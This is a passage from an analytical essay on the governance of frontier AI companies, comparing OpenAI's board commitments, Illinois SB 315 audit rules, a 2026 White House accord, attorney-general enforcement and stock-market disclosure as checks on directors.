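Directors' stakes are easier to limit because there are so few directors. If OpenAI's 2019 rules had also covered stakes in its main suppliers and customers, they would have applied to Altman's and D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras. Anthropic bars its trustees from holding any stake but lets its directors own shares. A strict rule for directors would exclude many people who run technology companies, and some boards would be weaker without their experience.

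### What outside rules ask of directors

Governments have begun to address the same weaknesses from outside the companies. The two main texts of 2026, SB 315 and the White House accord, require less of directors than OpenAI's memorandum of understanding, but they apply to more companies.

| | OpenAI's memorandum | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | OpenAI | Large frontier developers | Six signatories, who volunteered |
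| What directors must do | Put the mission first on safety; a committee can halt releases | Receive employees' reports each quarter | An independent committee oversees controls and makes sure problems are fixed |
| Outside check | California's attorney general | Annual audit from 2028 | External auditor or evaluator |
| Penalty | Court action | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None |

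#### Attorneys general

Attorneys general can hold OpenAI's directors to the charity's purpose, but purposes are often vague. Musk went to court to enforce a promise that OpenAI would develop its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", and ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) observed that the board decides when the promise applies. An attorney general is better placed to act on a broken written condition or a director's secret profit than on a board's judgment that a model is safe enough to sell.

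This check is also largely missing at Anthropic. Its Trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries who could sue. Its legal advisers have said that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* describes this as odd, because stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money but are unlikely to sue those who let the company make money unsafely.

#### Audits in Illinois

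SB 315 is the only American AI law that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must let the auditor see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's safety and transparency rules, and whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state.

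The Illinois General Assembly did not require the auditor to meet the board, or the board to respond to the audit report. A company must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the sections on incidents and audits set no deadline for telling its own directors. The state could therefore learn of an incident before the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The audit report would still help a board that asked for it, because management did not write it.

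The fines are small for companies of this size, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A published report of serious failings would probably worry a lab more, since customers, investors and regulators could all use it. Another useful rule requires companies to send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal dangers that a board focused on product releases would miss.

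#### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The signatories also agreed that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

The text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for "an independent committee of the board of directors" that must receive reports from the internal teams and outside evaluators, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg described a smaller task for boards, which was to review auditors' reports independently.

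But the accord does not define "independent" or give the committee a right to stop a release. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. OpenAI could therefore point to its Safety and Security Committee, even though some of the committee's members also govern the company. Meta or xAI could appoint a committee whose members the founder can replace.

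Executives made these promises on behalf of boards that are supposed to supervise them. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, is not one of its directors. The accord has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord's practical value may be that outside directors can quote it. For example, a director who wants an evaluator's full report can now point out that the chief executive promised it.

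### What a stock-market listing would reveal

Stavros Gadinis thinks a stock market listing could do as much to hold Anthropic to its mission as the mechanisms in its corporate structure. He told La Nación that once the company is public, many more people will ask it questions, and it will answer partly because securities law requires it to and partly because it wants investors' trust. Google and Microsoft already report regularly on their efforts to develop AI responsibly.

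Anthropic's prospectus supports him, since it explained the founders' voting power in detail before any shares were sold to the public. Directors also have a personal reason to ask harder questions, because investors can sue them over serious misstatements in a prospectus.

Securities law, however, mainly requires companies to publish what matters to investors. A near miss that costs the company nothing might never appear in its reports, even if it could have hurt thousands of people. Meta has published its accounts for more than a decade, yet its shareholders still have little power over Zuckerberg. Disclosure helps most when somebody can act on it, and at Anthropic that would be the trustees and the directors they elect.

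### Can regulation do the board's job?

Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that governments must regulate AI because self-governance could not withstand profit incentives. They thought OpenAI's experience showed that even an unusually independent board could not resist that pressure.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had replaced them on the board, replied in the same magazine within days. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) described a week of "dueling op-eds". Taylor and Summers did not accept the two women's account of events at OpenAI. They cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not led to Altman's dismissal, and said both former directors had given the review ample input. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.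 They also played down the launch of ChatGPT, describing it as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

Taylor and Summers's reply deals mostly with Altman's character and conduct. Even if they were right about him, Toner and McCauley might still have been right about incentives, because an honest chief executive also has to satisfy investors and keep his staff. The age of ChatGPT's underlying model is relevant to how risky the launch was, but not to whether the directors should have been told about it first. WilmerHale's finding about safety does not address the former directors' complaint about trust.

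The critic Gary Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the old board proved its good faith by agreeing to restore Altman rather than let the company collapse. That agreement also supports the argument in The Economist, since the directors had the legal right to refuse.

OpenAI has since moved some way toward their conclusion. After the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California's governor in a letter for stronger safety rules, including independent audits and controls for shutting models down, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Such rules would also bind its competitors, so OpenAI can benefit from them even if it hasn't changed its mind about its former directors.

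Regulation could also strengthen a board by holding competing labs to the same safety standard. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could escape their directors' authority by moving to Microsoft. If both companies had to meet the same standard, employees and investors would gain less by leaving a cautious lab. A director who wanted to delay a model could say that every competitor faced the same test.

Regulators in turn need someone inside the company who will act on what they find. An annual audit cannot stop an experiment that goes wrong over a weekend, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Yoshino and Lemos think law is necessary but will always lag behind the technology, so they want independent bodies that can respond faster. Caputo prefers democratic oversight to internal control, but would still strengthen boards and safety teams. A government could depend much less on directors if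 it put its own inspectors inside the labs and gave them the power to stop work. Neither Illinois nor the White House has chosen to do that, so how well their rules work will depend on the boards and managers who receive the reports.
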